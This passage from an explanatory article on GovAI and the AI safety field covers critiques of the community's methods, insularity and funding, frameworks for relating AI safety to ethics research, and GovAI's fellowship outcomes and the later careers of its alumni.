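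One reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea with objectionable origins can still be right. Ding's comparison of chip production, for instance, does not depend on any view of transhumanism. Gebru and Torres would also have to show that discriminatory attitudes affected particular pieces of governance research. However, their complaint about accountability does not rely on this history, and it applies to laboratories that say they are building AGI for everyone's benefit while deciding for themselves how to do it.

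Gebru and Torres advise building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety tests. At FHI, Drexler had argued in a 2019 report that many specialised AI services could provide much of the benefit of superintelligence without a single machine pursuing goals of its own. He was more enthusiastic about very advanced AI than Gebru and Torres are, but both proposals avoid building an all-purpose agent.

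*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the wider AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. It covers forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community building through web forums and career advice. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the public debate. GovAI did most of these things: it surveyed researchers about the future of AI and ran fellowships, and its staff won forum prizes and gave interviews to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists.

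These practices are common in academic fields, which also have prizes, conferences and former students in influential positions. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their detailed analysis, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than fairness research. Their most convincing evidence concerns funding. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, and this money strengthened the community within months. A small group of donors could expand the community around one view of AI much faster than universities normally create posts. The fund closed after FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that year.

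Later writers have sometimes cited the study for stronger claims than it makes. It reports that the community has gained influence, but Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research" and policymaking.

People within the effective altruism movement have made similar criticisms. The post *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* called the movement relatively homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and warned that this could leave it with blind spots. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. GovAI was less isolated, since it worked inside a university and published partly through academic journals and conferences. The rest of the field could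 remedy its insularity by making its work easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing.

### Speculation and democracy

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most developed argument about method in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". Cremer had been a research scholar at FHI, and Kemp had written about international institutions with Cihon and Maas. They argued that the study of existential risk relied too much on a particular set of ideas, including transhumanism and longtermism, that most people do not share. They wanted researchers to study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad human extinction would be, and to involve a wider range of people in decisions about risk.

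The Vulnerable World Hypothesis gives people good reason to ask how a few philosophers estimate the danger of a new technology, because their estimate could help to justify surveillance of everyone.

This objection applies less to GovAI's empirical work, because other researchers can check a survey, a legal precedent or a count of semiconductor factories without accepting longtermism. The group also surveyed the public, but answering a questionnaire gives people no power over the research or the decisions it informs. The critics are largely right that the evidence about extinction is speculative. Campos and Schiff accept that researchers can't yet observe some of the dangers they worry about, and so get little feedback on whether their strategies work. But anyone who waits for that feedback may get it too late to use.

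### Four questions in place of two camps

Carina Prunkl, a GovAI affiliate, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, thought that the usual labels made these disagreements worse. In "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020), they divided the dispute into four questions about what a researcher gives priority to:

- **Capabilities:** current AI systems, or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** effects now, or effects far in the future?
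- **Certainty:** well-understood problems, or more speculative ones?
- **Extremity:** effects of any size, or mainly the largest?

One researcher might study how biased hiring software will affect inequality over 50 years, while another studies whether today's image analysis could expose nuclear submarines. Calling the first "near-term" and the second "long-term" hides that both study existing technology. The first is interested in its distant effects, and the second in a more extreme danger.

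The scheme clarifies arguments but may not change many minds. If most people who study advanced systems also care about distant, uncertain and extreme effects, the two old labels are still a good summary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the connections among more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers still work mostly within their own communities, with fragile links between them. It recommends shared research programmes and venues.

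In 2020, GovAI helped organise a NeurIPS workshop on the wider effects of AI research. Its speakers included Gebru and Deborah Raji, a leading researcher on auditing algorithms.

Charlotte Stix and Maas suggested in 2021 that the two sides could agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. For example, one person might support an independent audit because it can find racial bias, and another because it can find signs of deception. This approach stops working when the auditor has a limited budget and must choose which test to run first.

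Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics by defining AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. This definition does not favour any particular risk, but it also does not help in comparing a small chance of an enormous harm with the certainty of a smaller one, which is what the two communities disagree about most.

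### Fellowships and later careers

GovAI tried to influence the field through fellowships as well as papers. In 2019 its first fellowship received more than 250 applications and took five fellows, about 2 per cent. GovAI reported that by 2025 its three-month fellowships attracted 18,000 applications and 81 fellows took part, though the director's introduction to the same report gives the number of fellows as 74. The 2019 applications show that many people wanted to enter the field when it had few jobs. Much of the later interest came from the general excitement about AI after ChatGPT.

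According to GovAI, about 60 per cent of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That is a good result for a training programme, but GovAI chose the fellows from thousands of people who were already interested, and some would have found such jobs anyway. Comparing narrowly accepted fellows with narrowly rejected applicants would give a much better idea of what the fellowship adds.

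Former members and affiliates from the Oxford years have reached some influential posts:

| Person | Later posts |
|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI; chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI; Institute for Law & AI |
| Markus Anderljung | Stayed at GovAI; a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
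| Helen Toner | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; OpenAI's board |
| Jeffrey Ding | George Washington University |
| Baobao Zhang | Cornell University; Syracuse University |

This list shows that employers in several sectors valued people with this background. It cannot show how much GovAI helped their careers, because it includes only people who became prominent, and several of them already had strong qualifications or other affiliations. A complete list would include everyone who worked at GovAI before 2021, even those who left the field.

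Holding a post also does not guarantee influence. Toner and other board members voted to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left the board.

Former GovAI researchers who moved to OpenAI or Google DeepMind may persuade colleagues to take more care, as Dafoe's theory of impact would predict. Critics can answer that the public loses an independent adviser when a respected researcher joins a company and gains a financial interest in its success. Laboratories seldom publish what these researchers recommended when safety conflicted with a product launch, or what the company did next, so outsiders usually lack the evidence to decide between the two interpretations.
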